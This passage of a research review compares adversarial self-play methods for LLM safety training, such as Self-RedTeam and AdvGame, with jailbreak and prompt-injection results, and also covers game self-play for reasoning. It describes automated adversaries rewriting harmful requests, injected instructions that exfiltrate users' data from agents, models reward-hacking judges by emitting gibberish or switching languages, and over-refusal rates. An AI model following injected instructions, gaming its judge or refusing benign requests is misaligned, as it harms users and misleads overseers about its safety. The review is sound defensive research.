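For s = 1, the solver can answer harmfully half the time and still meet the bound, even at a real equilibrium. Suppose the adversary always sends a prompt to which refusal is the best reply, so the value of the game is 0. Suppose also that the solver would answer some other prompt perfectly half the time and harmfully the other half. The adversary gains nothing by switching to that prompt, and the solver loses nothing by its harmful answers because the adversary never sends it. Capping the score of safe answers at 0 would rule this out, but the judge would then no longer reward usefulness.

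The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge labels a harmful answer as safe, the equilibrium solver may give that answer. With the payoffs Self-RedTeam uses, the theorem's claim also requires the weight h to be larger than the weight f. If they are equal, a harmful answer to a benign prompt scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Liu and colleagues treat the terms for format and intent as limits on the policies each player may use, and conclude that the theorem holds against every allowed adversary. These limits cause a difficulty for the proof, because a solver that may not refuse benign requests cannot switch to refusing everything, and an adversary that must keep the intent of its seeds cannot send one harmful prompt every time. We can repair the argument by applying it only to harmful prompts. The solver could refuse those and treat benign ones as before, while the adversary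 could send its most damaging prompt for every harmful seed. This repair assumes that the solver can tell harmful prompts from benign ones, which the adversary tries to prevent. In practice, the limits are only finite penalties, so even the repaired result would hold approximately.

The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They are encouraged that the solver's answers to its own adversary became almost entirely harmless, but a solver's success against the adversary it trained with is only weak evidence of low exploitability.

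### Results on fixed tests

The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Four had already had safety training, and the fifth was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model in the solver's role alone, on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives results on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts for runs in which both kinds of training included the conversation examples. The last two columns show how often the trained model answered benign requests written to look harmful.

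| Model | Attack success before training | After fixed prompts | After Self-RedTeam | Benign answered, fixed prompts | Benign answered, Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
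| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

Self-RedTeam had the lower attack success rate on every model, and on most of them over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) rose by only one or two points. The largest improvement was on the model without safety training, where over-refusal also rose much more.

The advantage was smaller on other tests. On DAN, an older collection of adversarial prompts, the two kinds of training gave results within one percentage point of each other on all four safety-trained models. The gap was widest on WildJailbreak, perhaps partly because it also supplied the seeds for training.

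A more basic problem with the comparison is that, judging by how Liu and colleagues describe their data, the solver-only runs used only the plain seeds, with no rewritten prompts. Some of Self-RedTeam's advantage could therefore come simply from training on disguised requests, rather than from an adversary that keeps learning. Training a solver on rewritten prompts from a frozen adversary would separate the two effects.

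Results for several versions of the 14B model show the effects of the other components. Conversation quality here is the share of the model's replies that a judge prefers to a stronger model's, adjusted for length.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 14B | WildJailbreak attack success | Benign answered | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| fixed prompts | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
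| self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| fixed prompts and conversation examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| self-play and conversation examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Adding the conversation examples restored the quality of ordinary replies but reduced the improvement in safety by ten points. On this model, leaving out the hidden reasoning worked about as well as adding the examples. It led to fewer successful attacks but slightly more refusals. The same change failed on the ordinary Llama model, which then answered only 53% of the benign requests.

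Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with two other safety methods on that Llama model. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of its prompts, had an attack success rate of 13.8% on WildJailbreak, compared with 19.2% for a Self-RedTeam run. But the model then answered 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, while the Self-RedTeam model answered 94.8%. CircuitBreaker kept over-refusal low. Its attack success rate was lower than Self-RedTeam's on DAN (5% compared with 21.3%) but higher on WildJailbreak, at 31.2%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CircuitBreaker had almost no effect.

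A solver can lower the measured success of attacks against it by learning the judge's mistakes. To check for this, the researchers trained the 7B Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still used WildGuard for the tests that need a judge. Eight of eleven safety metrics improved further. We would expect the opposite if the earlier gains had come from fooling WildGuard, though the two judges may still make some of the same mistakes.

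Self-play took 44 to 48% longer than solver-only training because the model also has to write adversarial prompts. Training the Llama model took 2 hours 43 minutes instead of 1 hour 51 minutes on four H200 graphics processors. With the conversation examples, self-play took no longer for Llama and about 15% longer for the 7B Qwen model.

### Attacks that adapt to the solver

Because fixed prompts don't adapt to a solver's defences, Liu and colleagues tested the three Qwen models against three automated attack methods that do. PAIR and AutoDAN search for a single successful prompt, while X-Teaming attacks over several turns of conversation. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after Self-RedTeam.

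| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Every rate fell, even though the judges in these tests were not the one used in training. The multi-turn attacks still worked most of the time. They covered only 50 harmful goals, so the drop on the 7B model amounts to four goals and could be chance. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so its adversary cannot make attacks that take several turns.

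The single-prompt results are a more direct test of the theorem. PAIR found a successful prompt for between 10% and 20% of its goals, and the solver generated its responses without random sampling in these safety tests. The trained models were therefore not at the equilibrium the theorem describes, unless the judges disagreed about what counts as harmful.

These tests did not include a solver-only model, so they do not show whether self-play protects better against adaptive attacks than training on fixed prompts does. Liu and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning to train a new adversary against the finished solver, the test that revealed weaknesses in the defended Go programs.

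### Does the adversary keep finding new attacks?

An adversary that trains against a frozen solver has little incentive to vary its attacks, because once it finds one that works, repeating it is a best response. Liu and colleagues trained such an adversary and used GPT-4o to help sort about 250 of its prompts into a published list of 35 strategies. One strategy accounted for 86% of the prompts. The adversary had also stopped keeping to its task, and only about 60% of its rewritten prompts still had the same label as the originals.

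With self-play, no strategy accounted for more than 30%. We can express the difference as an effective number of strategies, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution in bits. For example, four strategies used equally often have an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4. The effective number was 1.9 for the adversary with a frozen opponent and 4.6 for self-play, which is still small for a list of 35 strategies. Self-play gives the higher number because a solver that is also learning blocks the most common attack, so the adversary has to switch to another.

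Bullwinkel and colleagues got a less favourable result with a different learning algorithm. The adversary's prompts became much more alike even though the solver was learning too, and two recent techniques for preserving variety did not solve the problem. Playing against a solver that keeps learning is therefore not enough by itself to keep the adversary's attacks diverse, and a solver trained on a narrow range of attacks may be unprepared for others.

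### Training two separate models

AdvGRPO uses separate models for the adversary and the solver, and alternates between them, freezing one for a number of steps while the other learns. *MAGIC* (2026) does the same, and AdvGame also uses separate models. In AdvGRPO the adversary first trains alone, because it would have nothing to learn from if the solver started out far ahead. It can also attack over several turns, reading each reply before it writes the next prompt, and it receives a reward for every turn.

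The learning algorithm is GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same goal. If the attempts earn rewards with average μ and standard deviation σ, an attempt with reward r gets the credit

A = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The success gets a credit of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, none gets any credit and the model learns nothing from that goal, which is one reason to keep the two sides evenly matched. This way of assigning credit may also help explain the loss of variety, since a strategy that wins slightly more often gains probability at every step until the adversary rarely tries the alternatives.

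When the goal is harmful, the adversary earns a score a between 0 and 1 for how fully the solver's reply meets it, and the solver earns 1 − a. The two rewards add up to 1, so this part of the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. The adversary also earns more for a coherent prompt that keeps to its goal, and the solver for helpful answers to benign requests, but these rewards are not zero-sum.

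Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and added rules, some of which keep the players from exploiting it. A solver asked a question in English gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer are non-Latin, because it could otherwise avoid a bad score by switching languages. An adversary gets no reward if its prompt shows signs of answering the harmful request itself, a common failure in the longer conversations.

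The adversaries had 7 or 14 billion parameters and the solver was the 7B Qwen model, to allow comparison with earlier methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their solvers reached competitive safety and kept their general abilities. They also found that removing a model's safety training does not by itself make it a good attacker, so the adversary has to learn to attack through further training.

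### Use in deployed agents

Companies have applied adversarial training to agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf by reading web pages, sending messages or using other software. The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The agent may then follow them instead of the user's.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training the agent in the company's web browser against an adversary. The adversary is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections. Before it finalizes an attack, it can test a draft on a simulated copy of the agent and read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so the company's adversary has an advantage over real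 attackers. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent on the strongest attacks, prioritizing those the current version failed to resist, and released one of these versions to all users of the browser. This is closer to a fast version of the old rounds than to Self-RedTeam, where both roles learn at every step. The company published no attack success rates from before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

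Published defences that stop most known attacks generally do much worse against stronger attackers that adapt to them. Google DeepMind (2025) describes automated red teaming that constantly attacks its Gemini models to find weaknesses, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on training Gemini 2.5 with the attacks that such methods produce. The training protected Gemini only in part. In Google's tests, three automated methods searched for hidden instructions that would make the model send a user's private information to an attacker. The best instructions from each method worked in 31 to 64% of test conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, down from 88 to 99% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google credits the training for the improvement, although the two models also differ in other ways.

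## Should the attacker's goal be the exact opposite, and should the roles share weights?

In Self-RedTeam, the adversary's payoff is the negative of the solver's, and both roles share one set of weights. Two later papers dispute these choices. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Anselm Paulus and colleagues argue for a non-zero-sum game between two separate models, and call their method AdvGame. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) keep the zero-sum payoff but give each role its own trainable weights.

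### The gibberish problem

A model that receives a harmful request can comply, deflect or produce gibberish. In AdvGame, deflecting means engaging with the user while giving only safe, related information. Gibberish is not a good deflection, so the solver scores badly for it. If the adversary's payoff is the exact opposite of the solver's, the adversary scores well even though it got no harmful answer. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the adversary's task too easy. It can win by confusing the solver, which then gets little practice against real attacks.

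In AdvGame, the solver earns reward for deflecting harmful requests and complying with benign ones. The adversary earns reward when the solver complies with a request from a harmful seed or deflects one from a benign seed.

| Reply to a harmful request | Solver's reward | Adversary's reward, exact opposition | Adversary's reward, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe deflection | high | low | low |
| harmful answer | low | high | high |
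| gibberish | low | high | low |

When the solver's replies are readable, the players' interests remain nearly opposite, because AdvGame's judge treats deflection as the opposite of compliance. The main difference is that both players now lose when the solver produces gibberish.

The severity of the problem depends on the judge. Self-RedTeam's judge has no label for gibberish. Suppose it counts gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. On a harmful prompt, the solver then gets h − f instead of the h + f it would get for refusing, so the adversary gains, though it would gain more from a harmful answer. On a benign prompt, the solver gets h + f for gibberish, the highest possible payoff. The solver can therefore also score well without helping anyone, and only the penalty for moving away from the original model and the added conversation examples discourage this.

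Paulus and colleagues did not run AdvGame with exactly opposed rewards, so their experiments do not show how much the change of payoff matters.

### Can refusing everything be an equilibrium?

La Malfa and colleagues find a different weakness in the zero-sum game. The simplified version behind Self-RedTeam's theorem has a Nash equilibrium in which the solver refuses every prompt. Scores in this version range from −1 to 1, and a refusal always scores 0. If the adversary sends only prompts for which no reply scores above 0, the solver can do no better than refuse them all. The adversary cannot lower the score of a solver that refuses everything, so neither side gains by changing its strategy.

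A solver that refuses harmful prompts and answers all others perfectly is also at equilibrium with this adversary. Both solvers earn 0, because the adversary never sends a prompt that would distinguish them. Reaching an equilibrium therefore does not guarantee a useful model.

La Malfa and colleagues also prove that a small change in the adversary's mix of prompts has little effect on the payoff of any fixed solver. If the old and new mixes differ by a total variation distance of δ (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts), the payoff changes by at most 2δ. So if 5% of the adversary's prompts change, the solver can gain at most 0.1 by no longer refusing everything.

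This result applies to the simplified game, not the one Self-RedTeam uses in practice. Half of Self-RedTeam's seeds are benign, and refusing those lowers the solver's reward. On an even mix, a solver that refuses everything averages h, while one that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart earns h + f. The adversary also does better by sending benign prompts to a solver that refuses everything, because it loses only h − f on each, compared with h + f on each harmful prompt. The solver's best response is then to start answering.

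La Malfa and colleagues tested the three Qwen models trained in Self-RedTeam on benign WildJailbreak requests that are written to look harmful. Each model answered at least 99% of them.

### How AdvGame trains its players

For each seed, AdvGame's adversary writes two prompts, and the solver writes two replies to each. A judge model first rules out prompts that have changed the seed's meaning, then picks the better reply to each prompt, and then compares those two replies to pick the better prompt. Because the adversary is judged only on the solver's better replies, it trains against a slightly stronger solver than the current one.

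Both players learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which only needs to know which of two texts won. DPO assumes that each text has a hidden quality R, and that text y beats text y′ with probability σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If y_w is the winner and y_l the loser, the model adjusts its weights to reduce

−log σ( β · log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

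Here π_ref is the model before training. With AdvGame's β of 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.63 if the winner's probability doubles and the loser's halves.

In AdvGame, the training texts are written by copies of the models, and each copy's weights are a moving average of the current model's weights. EMAgnet also used a moving average, but as the target of a penalty. AdvGame's decay rate is 0.95. This normally means that each update keeps 95% of the old average and adds 5% of the current weights, but the paper's formula reverses these shares.

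Paulus and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium if both players pay a penalty for moving away from their starting models. At this equilibrium, the probability of each reply y is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

But R depends on whether the seed was harmful, so the solver in the proof must know the seed. The real solver sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer whether the seed was harmful, while the adversary tries to mislead it. The proof therefore leaves out the main difficulty of the game.

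### What produced AdvGame's results?

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B as the solver, with a second copy as the adversary and the 32-billion-parameter version as the judge. The table gives attack success rates. The first four tests use fixed prompts, and the last three use automated methods that adapt to the model under attack.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
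| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame had the lowest rate on every test except GCG, whose prompts are not readable text. It answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's benign requests, compared with 98.4% for Self-RedTeam. The results were worse on Llama 3.1 8B, where AdvGame answered only 69.9% of those requests, down from 98.8% before training, and DAN prompts still succeeded 42% of the time.

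AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its payoff, judge, learning algorithm, and use of separate models and moving averages. To find out which parts matter, Paulus and colleagues changed some of them one at a time on Qwen 2.5 7B. One run used a "fixed" adversary that rewrites prompts but learns only to put them in the right format, a comparison missing from the Self-RedTeam experiments.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
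|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| fixed adversary | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| judge sees one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

With the fixed adversary, the solver achieved 99% of the full method's reduction in attack success on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Most of the improvement on these tests therefore did not require an adversary that learns to attack. The improvement may have required an adversary that rewrites prompts, since no run used the plain seeds alone. A learning adversary might matter more against adaptive attacks, which this comparison did not include.

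Removing the moving average did far more damage. The solver then did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it still trained with AdvGame's payoff and a separate adversary, so those two changes alone cannot explain AdvGame's lead. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own latest output overreacts to recent changes, and that averaging smooths this out. AdvGame also uses the averaged model as its final model, so removing the average changes both the training texts and the weights tested.

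The moving average does not help every algorithm. Adding it to a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO raised attack success from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. GRPO is designed to train a model on its own texts, whereas DPO can train it on texts that another model wrote.

The judge also mattered more than the adversary's learning. AdvGame's pairwise judge scores the two replies together, while a pointwise judge scores them separately, which language models do less consistently. The players earned higher rewards in training with the pointwise judge, but the solver did worse on all three safety tests and on conversation quality. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Rewards were also higher with a 7B judge than with the 32B one, but rewards from different judges are not directly comparable,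 so the test results are better evidence.

### Do the two roles' gradients conflict?

According to La Malfa and colleagues, shared weights weaken both players. Any update that improves one role also changes the other, so the two roles' updates can conflict. They expect the model to settle into "self-consistency", in which it avoids writing prompts it can already resist but does not discover stronger attacks.

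Their derivation needs a correction before we can test this claim. Let J(θ) be the solver's average payoff when a model with weights θ plays both roles. They define the solver's objective as J(θ) and the adversary's as −J(θ). The full gradients of these objectives, ∇J and −∇J, add up to zero, so a model updated with both would never change.

Models do change in practice because each role gets credit only for the tokens it wrote itself. Let x be the adversary's prompt, y the solver's reply and r the solver's payoff. The two roles then contribute

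g_S = E[ r · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

g_A = −E[ r · ∇ log π(x) ]

and the model takes a step of size η in the direction g_S + g_A. This is the sum that La Malfa and colleagues go on to analyse. For a small step, the solver's payoff against the old adversary changes by

η · ( |g_S|² + g_S · g_A )

The adversary's payoff against the old solver changes by η · (|g_A|² + g_S · g_A). With separate weights, the term g_S · g_A disappears from both expressions. Sharing weights therefore slows both roles down if g_S · g_A is negative and speeds both up if it is positive.

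The derivation does not show that this product is negative. The two roles receive different instructions, so one network can hold two very different policies. If training under one set of instructions had no effect on behaviour under the other, the product would be zero and sharing weights would do no harm. La Malfa and colleagues also point out that the shared model learns to avoid prompts that fail. But a separate adversary would learn this too, since policy-gradient training makes any unsuccessful action less likely.

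The Self-RedTeam adversary built on Llama often refused to write prompts, which is some evidence that the roles interfere. Paulus and colleagues are also concerned that a shared model can still write attacks after training when given the right instructions. Developers who use two models can leave the adversary out of the finished product.

### Separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues' own method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a small add-on for each role. These add-ons are LoRA adapters, which replace a weight matrix W with

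W + B·A

where only B and A are trainable, and both are thin. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The adapters added between 0.9% and 3.3% to the size of the models. The payoff, the instructions and the judge all came from Self-RedTeam.

The table gives attack success rates for three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

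| Model | Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 3B | DAN | 67.7% | 60.3% | 32.0% |
| 3B | HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 7B | DAN | 61.3% | 42.3% | 38.3% |
| 7B | HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| 14B | DAN | 64.7% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
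| 14B | HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

Separate adapters were clearly better on the smallest model, the 3B. Results were mixed on the 7B model, and on the 14B model Self-RedTeam had the lower rate on WildJailbreak and HarmBench. The 3B model also kept more of its general ability with separate adapters, averaging 73.8% on five reasoning tests, compared with 67.1% under Self-RedTeam and 74.5% before training. Neither method reduced this score on the 14B model.

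The adapters in these experiments separated the roles and also limited how far the model could move from its starting point. That limit alone could explain why the 3B model kept its reasoning ability. Training one adapter for both roles would show how much the separation contributes.

Separating the roles did not make training stable. A rank-32 adapter for the 7B model worked normally after 50 steps but had collapsed by step 100. Its measured attack success was then 100% on WildJailbreak and DAN, and it answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless requests. Collapsed models typically produced long rows of exclamation marks. A test that counts any reply except a refusal as a successful attack would count these, which may explain the 100% rates. If such a test were the judge in training, the adversary could win by making the solver produce gibberish.

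### Which adversary is stronger?

La Malfa and colleagues also tested the two methods against each other. Each method's adversary rewrote 100 harmful requests and sent them to the original model and to the other method's solver. GPT-5.4 judged whether the replies gave substantial harmful help.

| Adversary | Original 3B | Other method's 3B solver | Original 7B | Other method's 7B solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
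| Self-RedTeam | 18% | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | 35% | 17% | 24% | 18% |

A high success rate in matches between methods could reflect a strong adversary or a weak solver, so the results against the original models are a better measure of the adversary's strength. Against those models, the adversary with its own adapter succeeded about twice as often as the Self-RedTeam adversary at 3B and more than twice as often at 7B. According to a GPT-5.4 analysis published by La Malfa and colleagues, the 3B Self-RedTeam adversary often wrote comments about improving a prompt instead of the prompt itself, which explains part of the difference at that size.

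A stronger adversary did not reliably produce a safer solver. At 7B, the two methods' solvers did about equally well on the fixed tests, even though one method's adversary was much stronger. AdvGame's run with a fixed adversary gave a similar result on HarmBench and a less similar one on WildJailbreak.

### MAGIC and TriPlay-RL

*MAGIC* compares training two separate models with training the solver alone. These are its results on Llama 3.1 8B:

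| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | WildJailbreak benign answered | XSTest harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.9% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| solver only | 2.8% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| solver and adversary | 4.1% | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| solver and adversary, with supervised fine-tuning | 28.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

Training the solver alone gave the lowest attack success, but the model then refused about a third of WildJailbreak's benign requests. Adding the adversary helped mainly by reducing these refusals. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, the adversary instead lowered attack success and slightly raised over-refusal. Comparing methods on attack success alone can therefore be misleading. The paper's main method, which includes supervised fine-tuning, gives up much of the safety gain to answer nearly all benign requests.

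*TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds a third learner, an evaluator that judges the exchanges, and trains the three in turn. The adversary is rewarded for successful attacks, for keeping the meaning of the original request and for variety, so its payoff is not the negative of the solver's. The reward for variety counters the tendency of adversaries to repeat one successful attack. Training the evaluator could correct some of its mistakes, but it also changes the payoff while the adversary and solver are learning.

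### Why figures for the same model differ

Three of these papers tested both the original Qwen 2.5 7B and its Self-RedTeam version, and the attack success rates they report often differ from paper to paper. Each cell gives the rate before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Test | Liu and colleagues | La Malfa and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 89.7% → 72.6% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
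| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 61.3% → 42.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 23.4% → 15.6% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 27.9% → 17.8% | 38.6% → 22.0% |

Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether replies were harmful, while the standard version of the test suite checks whether the model refused. A reply that neither refuses nor gives harmful help can count as a successful attack under the standard rule but not under theirs. This probably explains their lower WildJailbreak figure for the original model.

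The gap between the other two papers is harder to explain. They agree closely on WildGuardTest, but their figures for the original model on DAN differ by 22 points. That model had no further training, so the difference must come from the testing, perhaps from the judge or the settings for generating replies. Differences in testing also affect how large the benefit appears. On WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam lowered attack success by 37.5 points according to Liu and colleagues, but by only 17.1 according to La Malfa and colleagues. AdvGame's 8.5% on that test and the separate adapters' 75.6% come from different scoring rules, so comparing them greatly overstates the difference between the methods.

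## Can a language model improve by playing against itself or setting itself problems?

When two language models play tic-tac-toe or a word game, a short program can decide who wins by checking the rules, whereas a safety game relies on a judge that makes mistakes. Playing tic-tac-toe well has little practical use, so researchers train a model on games and then test it on mathematics, science questions and other reasoning tasks. Some replace the game with problems that the model writes for itself, which again raises the question of how to check the answers.

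### A word game with a secret

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. The defender tries to work out the word from the conversation and can end the game with a guess, winning if it is right and losing if it is wrong. If the players run out of turns, the game is a draw. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) had one model play both roles, adversary and solver.

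Cheng and colleagues used LLaMA 2 7B and Baichuan 2 13B, which could not reliably follow the rules at first. They therefore trained the models to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself with 30,000 secret words. In each of the three rounds of self-play that followed, a frozen copy of the model played both sides of many games, and the model then learned from the records. Learning from lost games made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability, so the model learned each role only from games that role had won. Training also included ordinary examples of instructions and answers.

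The table gives the geometric mean of the scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | LLaMA 2 7B | Baichuan 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| imitation, then instruction examples | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

Self-play training includes instruction examples, so the fairest baseline for one round of self-play is the model that trained on those examples after imitation. One round of self-play scores 0.49 points higher than this baseline on LLaMA and 0.29 higher on Baichuan. Three rounds score 1.38 and 0.95 points higher, but they also involve more training. On both models, imitation and instruction examples can account for about 60% of the total improvement.

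Cheng and colleagues also tried two guessing games in which the players do not oppose each other. After self-play, LLaMA scored 47.79 with Twenty Questions and 48.78 with Guess My City, both lower than before any training. The Twenty Questions result is weak evidence that opposition matters, because imitation had already lowered the score to 46.43. Self-play then raised it by 1.36 points, almost as much as the 1.47 points that the first round added in Adversarial Taboo. On Guess My City, self-play lowered the score, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the game's narrow range of topics.

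### SPIRAL and a baseline for each role

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, left out the imitation stage. Their models learned by playing text versions of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. At the end of the game, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. One set of weights plays both roles, as in Self-RedTeam, and training updates them as soon as each batch of games finishes.

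The two roles can have unequal chances. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example, and will collect positive rewards even for mediocre moves. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the rewards for each role p in each game G, and subtracts it from the reward R:

b_{G,p} ← 0.95 · b_{G,p} + 0.05 · R

A = R − b_{G,p}

Suppose the first player's average reward is 0.4 and the second's is −0.4. Subtracting each player's average as a baseline gives the first player a credit of 0.6 for a win and −1.4 for a loss, and the second player 1.4 for a win and −0.6 for a loss. A single average across both players would be 0, because their rewards in a zero-sum game always add up to 0, so subtracting it would change nothing. Subtracting a baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

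In a run without these baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than the name of its move. Its average score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150, and after step 200 its gradients were close to zero. With the baselines, replies stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters. Liu and colleagues attribute this "thinking collapse" to the noisy updates. The reward also doesn't directly encourage reasoning, since a good move earns the same with or without an explanation. SPIRAL also lacked the penalty that many other methods use to keep a model close to its starting point.

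The next table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by Qwen3 32B, a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
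| OctoThinker 8B Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play produced the highest average score for every model. But the gains of 8 to 10 points were all in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Llama and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

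### Does the gain come from the opponent?

Imitation produced more than half of the improvement on both Qwen models, even though it involves no opponent that learns. Some of that improvement may have little to do with strategy. In the version of SPIRAL's training that a later team published, the prompts for both the games and the mathematics tests include instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. A base model that learns to follow these instructions reliably will score better on the tests even if its reasoning is no better.

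Results from a game not used in training support this explanation. Before this training, Qwen3 4B won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, a simple gambling game, against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training only on tic-tac-toe, it won 97.6%, the same share as the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Playing tic-tac-toe teaches nothing about dice, so the model had probably learned mainly to produce usable moves.

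Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that did not learn. Playing against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse. Playing against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains levelled off below those of self-play. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that a changing opponent matters, because the games and the kind of learning were the same.

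The researchers' data on win rates are less convincing. One model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5% during training, which they interpret as the model learning to exploit a fixed opponent. The self-play model won 51 to 52% of games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier, which they interpret as continued learning. But a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against an earlier copy.

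The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for habits of reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions, to find out what carries over from games to mathematics. Late in training, the model being trained went through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The similarities are consistent with transfer, but they do not show that the model needed an opponent to acquire the habits. The paper's main comparisons do not include a more direct test, which would give another copy of the model the same amount of reinforcement learning on single-player puzzles or ordinary mathematics problems.

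In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL on Qwen3 4B Base with the official code and got much smaller gains than the original team. Each cell gives the score before and after self-play, and the last row averages the same eight benchmarks as the earlier results.

| Test | Liu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
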